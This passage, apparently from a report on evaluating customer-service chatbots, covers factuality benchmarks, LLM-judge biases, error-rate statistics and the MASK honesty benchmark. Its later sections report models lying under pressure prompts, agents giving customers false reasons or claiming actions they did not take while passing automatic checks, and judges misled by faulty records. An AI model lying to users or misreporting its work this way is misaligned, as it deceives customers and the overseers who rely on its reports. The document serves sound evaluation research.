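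The Grounding part most closely resembles answering from an operator's documents. In one item, the model receives a document about how American courts treat federal prosecutions over medical marijuana and is told to use nothing else. The user then asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, the original version had three language models judge each response. They first checked whether it was eligible, meaning that it adequately addressed the request, and then whether the document supported it. The eligibility check stops a model from scoring well with safe but useless replies. The 2025 suite kept the same prompts and updated the judges.

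In the Search part, every model uses the same web search engine, and many questions take several steps. For example, to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*), a model has to identify the creator, find the films he wrote and compare their dates. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the Search questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more accurate on the questions it attempted (89.7% against Gemini's 87.6%), but it abstained on 22.2% of all Search questions.

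The Parametric part tests recall without tools, as SimpleQA does. The ranking again depended on the measure used. Across all questions, o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), but GPT-5 abstained more often and was more accurate on the questions it attempted (64.3% to 58.2%).

The Multimodal part consists of questions about images. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it includes all of them and contradicts nothing known about the image. One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it got the position and colour of the artist's signature wrong. The best accuracy on this part was 46.9%.

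By March 2026 the top scores on three of the parts had risen slightly, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.56% and Parametric with 78.93%.

The judges in the Grounding part check only whether the supplied document supports the answer, so a model that repeated the return period from the furniture retailer's outdated page would pass. The test also supplies the right document, so it doesn't test the search that a deployed chatbot depends on.

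### Customer-service agents

Some chatbots can take actions as well as answer questions, such as recording a return or changing a booking. The best-known test of this is τ-bench (tau-bench), which the customer-service AI company Sierra introduced in 2024. A language model plays the customer, and the model under test gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a simulated database. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. Some tasks also require the replies to include specific information, such as a price.

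Checking the database is easy and objective, and it catches an agent that promises a refund and never issues one. But it can miss false statements that don't affect the database. Suppose a customer asks to return a mattress but has opened the packaging, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that refuses but gives a false reason, such as "the return period is 14 days", still passes. An agent also passes if it correctly records the return of a sofa but tells the customer to expect the refund in 3 days when refunds take 14. However, an agent that tells the customer only true things fails if it forgets to record the return.

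Later versions have harder tasks. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has to take actions, such as changing a setting, and the agent has to coordinate with them. In March 2026 Doroshenko reported that GLM-5-Turbo scored 98.5% on τ²-bench, which leaves little room to tell the leading models apart. τ³-Banking requires the agent to search a large, unstructured collection of documents before it acts, which makes the test more like a working service.

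*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much automatic checks can miss. The researchers, at the communications company Dialpad, derived 500 scenarios from workflows in real customer calls and ran 17 models on them. A program checked whether each agent had used the required tools, avoided or recovered from calls to unavailable ones, and ended the conversation. Five language models then judged the same transcripts on, among other things, whether the agent had followed the procedure and whether it had claimed to have done something it had not.

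GPT-5.4 passed 90.6% of the program's checks but, on average, only 45.0% of the judges' assessments. For Ministral 8B, a small model, the figures were 86.8% and 10.8%. An agent could also fail for departing from the procedure, so these gaps don't measure untruthfulness alone. The program's checks also differed from τ-bench's comparison of databases, and the judges disagreed widely, with pass rates for GPT-5.4 ranging from 33.8% to 58.6%. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat a passed automatic check as proof that the agent handled the customer properly.

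A benchmark can combine the two kinds of check. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, a task scores zero if the finished work contains any material hallucination, however good the rest of the work is. A customer-service test could use the same rule for false statements to the customer.

### What a score predicts about a particular service

Scores on factual-accuracy benchmarks depend heavily on which questions are selected, and the makers choose questions that models find hard. An accuracy of 55% on SimpleQA Verified therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot will give wrong answers to 45% of its customers. For the Parametric part of FACTS, for example, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. When Haas and colleagues corrected answers in SimpleQA, removed ambiguous questions and added acceptable ranges for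 numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. It fell back to 55.6% after they removed questions that all the leading models got right.

A benchmark may overstate a service's error rate, because most customers ask easier questions than these. But customers also ask about things that no model learned in training, such as a retailer's exception for mattresses, and a model without the right page could do far worse on those questions than its score suggests. An operator therefore can't estimate its own service's error rate by adjusting a benchmark score up or down.

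Model rankings carry over from one task to another better than absolute scores do, but only when the tasks are similar. In the FACTS results, o3 scored 57.1% on recall and 36.2% on grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall and 62.1% on grounding. An operator that picked o3 for its recall would have got the model that was worse at answering from documents. Rankings also vary by subject. Jackson and colleagues tested six domains and found that the leading model came from one of three developers, depending on the domain. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones.

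Contamination can inflate a score. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have memorised them in training. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. To limit this, Google and Artificial Analysis keep some of their questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 differed by an average of 0.2 points, so leaked questions do not seem to have distorted its results much overall. A retailer's own test questions are safer still, provided nobody publishes them.

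A benchmark also leaves out the operator's system prompt, which can greatly change a model's behaviour. Epoch AI's short instruction to guess almost eliminated abstention in models that had often declined to answer. A retailer's system prompt such as "always be helpful and never send customers away without an answer" might have a similar effect, and a model chosen for its low hallucination rate could start to guess. These accuracy scores also don't measure whether the model lies, which MASK tests separately.

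Benchmarks are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. For a chatbot that answers from documents, grounding scores and hallucination rates are better guides than recall. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit a system with search tools, because it can look up facts it lacks. Operators still have to test each shortlisted model with their own questions, documents and system prompt.

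## Grading answers and estimating the error rate

Testers have to measure the graders' error rate as well as the chatbot's, because graders also make mistakes. If the chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a grader who wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers will mark 9 of them as wrong, almost as many as the chatbot's 10 real errors.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a customer tells the furniture retailer's chatbot that they have ordered a bed and a mattress, and asks how returns work and when they would get their money back. The chatbot replies, "You can return the bed and the mattress within 30 days of delivery. Book a collection on our website, and we'll refund you within 3 days of collecting them."

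The reply contains four claims in two sentences. Graders check each claim against the reference answer and, if the reference doesn't cover it, against the current returns page.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the bed within 30 days of delivery | Right | Matches the reference answer |
| The customer can return the mattress within 30 days of delivery | Wrong | True only if the packaging is unopened |
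| The customer can book a collection on the website | Right | Not in the reference answer, but on the returns page |
| The refund arrives within 3 days of collection | Wrong | Refunds take 14 days |

Factual precision, the share of stated claims that are right, is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

Suppose the reference answer requires three facts: the 30-day period, the mattress exception and the 14-day wait for a refund. The reply includes only the 30-day period, so its factual recall is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%.

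Testers need both precision and recall. The reply "You have 30 days from delivery to return the bed" would have 100% precision but the same poor recall. A reply containing the whole returns page would score 100% on both, though the customer might miss the line about mattresses.

The scores also depend on how the graders work. If they used only the reference answer, as the automatic grader in CitizenQuery-UK did, they would find no support for the claim about booking a collection, and precision would fall to 25%. If they treated "the bed and the mattress" as one claim, they would count three claims, one of them right, and precision would be 33%. Testers therefore need a written rule for splitting answers, with examples, before they compare one version of a chatbot with another.

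An error rate requires a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, which neither score provides. A retailer can sensibly count an answer as wrong if it omits a required fact or makes a false claim that could change what the customer does. By that rule, this reply is wrong for two reasons, since the customer may unwrap the mattress and may count on money that hasn't arrived. A false claim about the colour of the delivery van would lower the precision without making the answer wrong. Testers should count abstentions separately and settle the rule before they see any results, because the way they grade borderline answers can easily move the error rate by a few points.

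### How far human graders agree

Cresta makes software for contact centres, including a tool that answers questions about customers' conversations, such as why customers chose a certain plan. In *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025), Cresta's researchers asked people to judge whether the tool's one-sentence claims were true to the conversations. Without guidelines, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28.

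Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two graders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same grade to 92. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because if each had passed 90 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

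Shin and colleagues gave annotators a procedure for checking claims part by part. For the claim "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", annotators first looked for explicit mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist. They then looked for evidence, which could be implicit, that the customer wanted a specific dentist and had made a choice. Finally, they checked the relation, in this case whether the dentist was the reason for the choice. If any part failed, they marked the whole claim non-factual.

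This raised kappa to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed 84 claims that reasonable people could grade either way. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing card was frustrated. The 0.82 therefore measures agreement on the 410 clearer claims that remained, of which 345 were factual and 65 were not. An operator can't discard its ambiguous answers, because customers receive those too, but it can report them separately.

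Graders should agree more often about a retailer's rules than about a caller's mood, because the rules are more definite, but they will still differ over how much an answer may leave out. The usual safeguard is to have two people who know the policy grade the same answers independently and a third settle their disagreements. If kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is low, the grading rule is probably vague, and testers should rewrite it before they automate grading.

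### Automatic graders

Expert grading is slow. AFAS, a Dutch software company, used a language model to draft replies to customers, but an employee had to check each draft before sending it. AFAS and the University of Groningen built a framework to do some of the checking, which Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) describe in *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* According to the university's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026), the researchers spent a day with the support staff to learn how they decide whether an answer is correct. They then combined those criteria with the company's internal documentation. The framework measures features of each answer by fixed rules and uses them to predict the rating the support staff would give, instead of asking a language model for a verdict.

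The researchers used two small sets of staff-rated answers (79 and 154), covering yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions. The framework caught 55% of the worst answers. That can save staff time by removing some obvious failures early, but nearly half of the worst answers would still get through, so AFAS could not safely rely on the framework alone to decide which replies to send. Fransen reports a possible saving of up to 15,000 working hours a year, but this is a projection and also depends on how many good answers the framework would hold back.

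Most automatic grading now relies on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) had judges label each answer as true, false, or not given, which covers refusals and irrelevant replies. Labeling non-answers separately helps developers decide what to fix, because a false answer may point to a fault in how the model wrote the answer, while a non-answer suggests that the search found nothing useful or that the documents don't contain the answer.

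The researchers generated 300 questions and reference answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles and put the questions to a chatbot that could search the same articles. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority decided: 239 true, 30 false and 31 not given. Six models from OpenAI and Google then judged the replies by three methods:

- With a single prompt, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returned a label.
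- With sequential decisions, the judge first checked whether the reply avoided the question. If it didn't, the judge compared it with the reference answer and decided whether any missing or extra information changed the meaning.
- With adaptive reasoning, the judge set itself up to a fixed number of intermediate questions and gave its confidence at each step.

A judge that labelled every reply true would have been right 80% of the time on this set and caught no errors at all. Dang and colleagues therefore reported accuracy separately for each label. These are some of their results:

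| Judge and method | True replies | False replies | Not given | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 95% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, sequential | 89% | 74% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, sequential | 97% | 55% | 93% | 82% |
| o1-mini, sequential | 90% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini, adaptive (3 steps) | 79% | 100% | 80% | 86% |

The judges have similar averages but would rate the same chatbot very differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed almost half of the false replies, while GPT-4o mini caught all of them but rejected a fifth of the true ones. There were only 30 false replies, so each one changes a judge's score in that column by more than three percentage points, and small differences there mean little. All six judges date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

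Adaptive reasoning also helps testers decide which verdicts a person should check. The system multiplies together the judge's confidence scores from each step, and sends the reply to a person if the product falls below a threshold. In one example, a chatbot replied only that a treasure "included silver coins", while the reference gave their number and dates and the kings they depicted. The judge's confidence was 0.7 about the material but 0.5 and 0.3 about the missing details, so the product was about 0.1. The human annotators had also disagreed about this reply. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, up to five steps and a threshold of 0.4, the system sent fewer than 30% of replies to a person, and these included over 90% of the ones the judge had mislabelled.

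In FECT, the best judge among 17 models was OpenAI's o1, with an F1 score of 0.86 for detecting non-factual claims. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that were correct with the share of non-factual claims that it flagged. Shin and colleagues gave the judges a version of the annotators' procedure. When the judges also wrote out their reasoning, the procedure raised GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.82 to 0.76. The researchers had formatted the prompt for o1, which may explain part of the difference. A testing team that changes its judge should therefore validate the prompt again, even if the wording stays the same.

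### Biases in LLM judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges chose the better of two responses rather than checking one answer against a reference, but several of the results are relevant to both tasks. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts' preferences 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, it scored 96.4% with a kappa of 0.84. LLM judges seem to be more accurate when there is a right answer, which is somewhat encouraging for factual grading.

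A judge's record on one benchmark is a poor guide to its record on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is sound, either. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, but it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers had shown every pair in both orders. Grading answers one at a time avoids this position bias, but a judge can still repeat other mistakes every time.

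The evidence on whether an answer's length affects a judge's verdict is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the two in any of their judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A testing team can check its own judge by padding some correct answers with harmless text, cutting filler from others, and seeing whether the verdicts change.

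Judges may also favour answers from models made by the company that made the judge. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested for this in three judges that graded short answers about the basics of literacy teaching. It counted how often each judge passed an answer that the other two had failed, compared answers from the judge's own company with the rest, and found no meaningful favouritism. All three judges agreed on 92.1% of the English answers and 97.0% of the Kiswahili ones, and a majority vote settled the others.

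Agreement between LLM judges is limited evidence that their grades are correct, because models trained in similar ways can share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked models to describe their own behaviour, and asked LLM judges and people to rate samples of it. The judges' ratings converged with the models' self-descriptions in a way that the people's ratings didn't. Adding judges doesn't remove a bias that they all share, so human graders need to check some of the answers, including some that every judge passed.

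The material that testers give a judge can also mislead it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer relies on a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 internet technical standards with known replacements. Each judge saw a question, an answer citing the old standard, and the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs, the judge also saw a line from a record of which standards were still in force. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from that record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as current. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

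| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges had enough information to spot the outdated citations but mostly followed the record instead. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had only amended. The retailer could create the same problem if its list of current pages still includes the one with the 60-day rule. The judge might then accept "60 days" as correct even when it is also given the new page.

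### Correcting the error rate for the judge's mistakes

Two figures describe how well a judge detects wrong answers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If e is the chatbot's true error rate, the judge flags some answers correctly and others by mistake:

flagged rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

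Solving for e gives the corrected error rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so what they call sensitivity is what this report calls specificity.

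Suppose the judge flags 12% of the retailer's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80. If its specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. If its specificity is 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.70, or 2.9%. The numbers per 1,000 answers show why five points of specificity make so much difference:

| Per 1,000 answers (rounded) | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
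| Flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 45 | 97 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 75 | 23 |
| Wrong answers missed | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong answers in total | 93 | 29 |

Most of the chatbot's answers are right, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a specificity of 0.90, they account for about four in five flags. Sensitivity matters much less here because it applies only to the few wrong answers. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 while specificity stays at 0.95 lowers the estimated error rate only from 9.3% to 8.2%.

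The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge overstates true error rates below 20% and understates those above it. When an operator improves a bad chatbot, the flagged rate therefore falls by less than the true error rate. If specificity were 0.88, the corrected rate would be zero, and at any lower specificity it would be negative. A negative result means that the flagged rate, the sensitivity or the specificity is inaccurate, and testers shouldn't report it as a perfect score.

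Testers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a set of answers that both experts and the judge have graded. It should not include answers that testers used while writing the judge's prompt, since the judge will look more accurate on those. Testers also shouldn't take the wrong answers only from those the judge has flagged, because that would make its sensitivity appear to be 100%.

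Suppose the experts' set contains 200 right answers, of which the judge passed 190, and 100 wrong ones, of which it flagged 80. The judge then flags 120 of 1,000 new answers. The method of Lee and colleagues accounts for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of new answers it flags. It gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% around the corrected error rate of 9.3%. Treating the sensitivity and specificity as exact would give an interval of about 7% to 12%, which is far too narrow. When Lee and colleagues simulated their method 10,000 times for each of a range of true accuracies, its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

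Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from specificity, so the experts should spend most of their time grading right answers. A formula in the same paper suggests grading about one wrong answer for every four right ones.

The experts might get a better estimate without the judge. If they graded 300 answers drawn at random and found 28 wrong, they would estimate an error rate of 9.3%, plus or minus 3.3 points, which is a narrower interval than the judge gives. At that error rate, they would have to read over 1,000 random answers to find 100 wrong ones for the judge's calibration set. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same number of human grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of responses, was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an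 easier benchmark. Judges are more useful when testers can calibrate once and then regrade thousands of answers each time somebody changes the system prompt.

That saving depends on the judge's error rates staying the same after each change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption is risky. Fiedler measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies every error in the inputs about elevenfold. In one comparison, using a single calibration for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. An operator that replaces its chatbot's model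 should have experts grade a fresh sample of the new model's answers.

Prediction-powered inference is a less fragile alternative. Experts grade a random sample of the chatbot's answers, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one:

estimate = experts' error rate on the small sample + λ × (judge's flagged rate on the large sample − judge's flagged rate on the small sample)

Testers choose the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate stays close to the experts' own figure. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method called PPI++ performed well where the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ becomes biased if the share of wrong answers in the experts' sample differs from that in the large sample. A calibration set that testers have deliberately filled with wrong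 answers is therefore unsuitable for PPI++.

### Confidence intervals and related questions

Even perfect grading leaves uncertainty, because the testers ask only some of the questions that customers might. If they grade n answers and a share p of them are wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 18 errors in 300 answers, p is 6% and the interval is 3.3% to 8.7%. The formula works poorly when errors are rare. Adding two errors and two correct answers before calculating improves it, which turns 18 in 300 into 20 in 304 and gives an interval of 3.8% to 9.4%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

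A weighted estimate needs its own interval. Testers square each group's share of real questions, multiply the result by that group's p × (1 − p) ÷ n, add these products across groups and put the sum under the square root. The retailer's weighted error rate of 6.0%, from 100 questions each on delivery, returns and safety, has a margin of 3.2 points. The safety group's own rate of 20% has a margin of almost 8 points, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The retailer will need many more than 100 safety answers to tell whether a change has improved them.

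These formulas assume that each answer is an independent check. Suppose the 300 answers came from asking 30 questions ten times each. If the chatbot doesn't know the mattress rule, it may fail that question all ten times, and the ten failures tell the testers little more than one would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 300 answers give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The margin of error around the 6% error rate grows from 2.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

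Different questions can also be related. CitizenQuery-UK has nine questions from each GOV.UK page, so a mistake about one page may lead to several wrong answers. Misspelled variants of a single staff question have the same effect. Testers can account for these groups with a bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the results, with replacement, and recalculating the error rate for each sample. The spread of those rates gives the interval. Each draw has to take a whole group, such as all nine questions from a page, rather than a single answer. Fiedler likewise recommends resampling in units that match the design of the test.

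A testing team with a fixed budget will usually learn more about the overall error rate by asking 300 questions once each than by asking 30 questions ten times each. Repeating questions is still useful, because it shows whether the chatbot gives different customers different answers to the same question.

### The rule of three and the Pieces settlement

If 300 graded answers contain no errors, the usual formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which is absurd. The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so:

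95% upper limit with no errors ≈ 3 ÷ n

If graders find no errors in 300 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. This assumes that they notice every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the upper limit rises to 1.25% (3.75 ÷ n, where n is the number of checks).

The rule makes very low advertised error rates hard to support. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and fewer than 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same limit, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In September 2024 the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that the figures were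 "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

The state released its claims in return for an assurance of voluntary compliance, which it filed in court for approval, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Pieces must explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The HIPAA Journal gives the agreement's term as five years. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. The company paid no financial settlement.

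To support a rate below 1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, 3 ÷ n has to be below 0.00001, so Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent checks without one severe error. A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. The company had enough summaries to check, since it had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million, but the labour would have been an obstacle. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

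An LLM judge could reduce the work, but the share of summaries it flags would be useless as an estimate of the error rate. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about 100 summaries in every 100,000, against at most one real error if the advertised rate was true. Clinicians could review the flagged summaries and discard the false alarms, but they would still have to allow for severe errors the judge missed. At a sensitivity of 80%, this raises the number of summaries to process to 375,000. Estimating that sensitivity requires a collection of known severe errors, and a company with so few of them would struggle to assemble one. It could plant errors in good summaries, but these might be easier for a judge to detect than the errors a language model makes by itself.

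## Testing for lies and misleading answers

An error rate shows how often a chatbot is wrong, but not why. Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot tells a customer that refunds take 3 days when they take 14. The model may have guessed, or the search may have returned an old page. The chatbot lied only if it had the right figure and gave a different one. Graders can't tell which happened by checking the answer against the returns page, because the answer is false in every case. They need a second answer from the same chatbot to the same question, given under no pressure to answer falsely.

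### How MASK detects a lie

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, works by comparing two such answers. It has 1,500 examples. The researchers published 1,000 and kept 500 private, so that they could notice if a model had merely adapted to the public ones. The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with one of the benchmark's propositions and an invented scenario:

1. The testers choose a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
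2. They give the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to state something false. For example, the model might play a press officer who has to write a release celebrating the government's victory over poverty.
3. Without the role or the pressure, they ask the model about the poverty rate three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
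4. An LLM judge reads every reply and extracts the answer it gives to the proposition. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no clear answer.
5. A program compares the extracted answers. If the press release puts poverty below 5% and the neutral answers put it above, the program records a lie.

The true figure plays no part in that comparison. The researchers use it only to measure accuracy, by checking the neutral answers against it.

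Ren and colleagues had people write the pressure prompts because model-generated ones were poor and repetitive. They avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which make a scenario look like a test, and claims of "new evidence", which might change what the model takes to be true. In one of the six categories of prompt, the system prompt gives the model private facts and a reason to hide them from the user. This category is the closest to how a customer-service chatbot is set up. It needs no neutral questions because the facts are already in the prompt.

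To check the automatic steps, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the program's 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, they also released it from its role and asked whether its previous reply had been true. Excluding evasive replies, its answers to this question matched the program's labels 83.6% of the time.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

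Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, which lied on 13.1% to 63.0% of examples. The table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of lies among only those examples where the model was clearly honest or clearly lied.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
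| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lying rate, but this tiny model seldom held a consistent belief or took a clear position. When it did both, it lied about half the time. A low lying rate can therefore reflect ignorance or evasion as well as honesty.

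This complicates the benchmark's best-known result. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, which Ren and colleagues scored as the share of examples without a lie. Larger models know more, so they have more beliefs to contradict. The correlation with honesty weakened when the researchers left out examples on which a model had no belief. In a post announcing the benchmark, they conclude only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, and say they aren't confident that it declines.

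Running each prompt only once also misses some of a model's lies. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the prompts where the model lied at least once, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. On a busy service, many customers ask the chatbot the same question, so a lie that appears in one run out of ten will still reach some of them.

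Some newer models score far better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic scored the test as Ren and colleagues did, its models' lying rate has fallen from 26.6% to under 5% in about a year. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of around 45% for Code World Model, a coding model, compared with 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

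The scores from xAI, the developer of Grok, are harder to interpret. In 2025 the company set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to a critic's post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI said it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but these come from a modified test, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. During training, xAI also penalises harmful tendencies such as deception, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from more honest models and how much from more lenient grading. Because the judge flags under 2% of replies, it can't be raising many false alarms, but it could be missing lies.

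A good MASK score may be a poor guide to a model's honesty in other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often each won as the impostor in a social deception game, and found no statistically significant link. With so few models, the comparison could have detected only a strong link.

### Belief, role-play and models that recognise a test

MASK depends on the idea that a model has beliefs it can contradict. Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean only an answer that the model gives consistently. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France would also direct a traveller to Paris when asked for the way to the capital. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which gives the definition some support.

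Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this reasoning has a gap, because the change of context between the neutral answers and the suspected lie may alter what the model takes to be true. The Google DeepMind researchers told Gemini, their company's model, that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but not when the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answers were mistaken, not dishonest. Similarly, a model that repeats a false return period from its operator's system prompt may believe it.

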